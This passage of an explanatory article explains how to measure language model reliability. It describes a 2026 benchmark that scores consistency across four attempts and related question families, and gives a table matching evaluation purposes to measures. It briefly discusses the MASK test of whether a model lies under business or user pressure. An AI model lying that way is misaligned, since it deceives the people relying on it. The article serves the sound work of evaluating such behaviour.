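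Google DeepMind's test of easy questions removes some of these uncertainties. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts, in families of four similar tasks. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the front mugs have no steam rising from them. The models are tested without search or other tools, so a changed answer can't come from a different web page.

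Its results use two measures. Pass@4 gives credit if at least one of four attempts is right, while pass<sup>4</sup> requires all four to be right. If a model has a 97% chance of answering a prompt correctly on each independent attempt, its pass@4 is almost 100% but its pass<sup>4</sup> is only about 89% (0.97<sup>4</sup>). The family version of pass<sup>4</sup> is stricter because the model must also be consistent across a family of related prompts.

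The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% on the strict family measure. The highest score on that measure was 92.4%, by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026). Among 12 representative models, the lowest was 18.6%, even though all 12 scored at least 98.5% when one success was enough, so being able to do the tasks didn't mean a model could be relied on to do them every time.

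GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 92.4% means that it was not fully consistent on about one question family in thirteen. Its error rate on single attempts is much lower. The questions are also harder for models than everyday easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five existing models had failed it at least once in four attempts. Most of the wrong answers (73%) involved seeing things in pictures, so the exam gives little information about recall of facts.

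The usual explanations for wrong answers miss the case where a model's answers are unstable. A model that miscounts mugs on one attempt in four is able to count them, and nobody has given it a reason to lie. MASK would probably record no belief for such a question, so an unreliable model could look more honest on MASK than a reliable one that lies just as often when it has a belief.

### Choosing a measure

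The right measure depends on what someone wants to do with the model.

| Purpose | Suitable measure | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Relying on answers without checking them | Wrong answers as a share of answers given | Whether the test questions resemble the real ones |
| Deciding which answers to check | AUROC of the model's confidence | How many errors have high confidence |
| Comparing how readily two models guess | Guesses on questions that both miss | Whether both had the same instructions |
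| Testing whether a model will lie for a business or user | Lies as a share of examples with a belief | How often the model evades the question |
| Judging whether its hedges are sincere | Match between wording and repeated answers | Whether the model repeats its errors |
| Running a task thousands of times without supervision | Share of tasks on which every attempt is right | Whether the tasks include realistic variations |

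Many of these figures are hard to interpret without a second one. A model may have a low share of wrong answers because it rarely answers, so the share of questions it answers correctly is needed too. A MASK score needs the share of examples on which the model had a belief, because otherwise a reader can't tell whether the model resisted pressure or had no belief to contradict.
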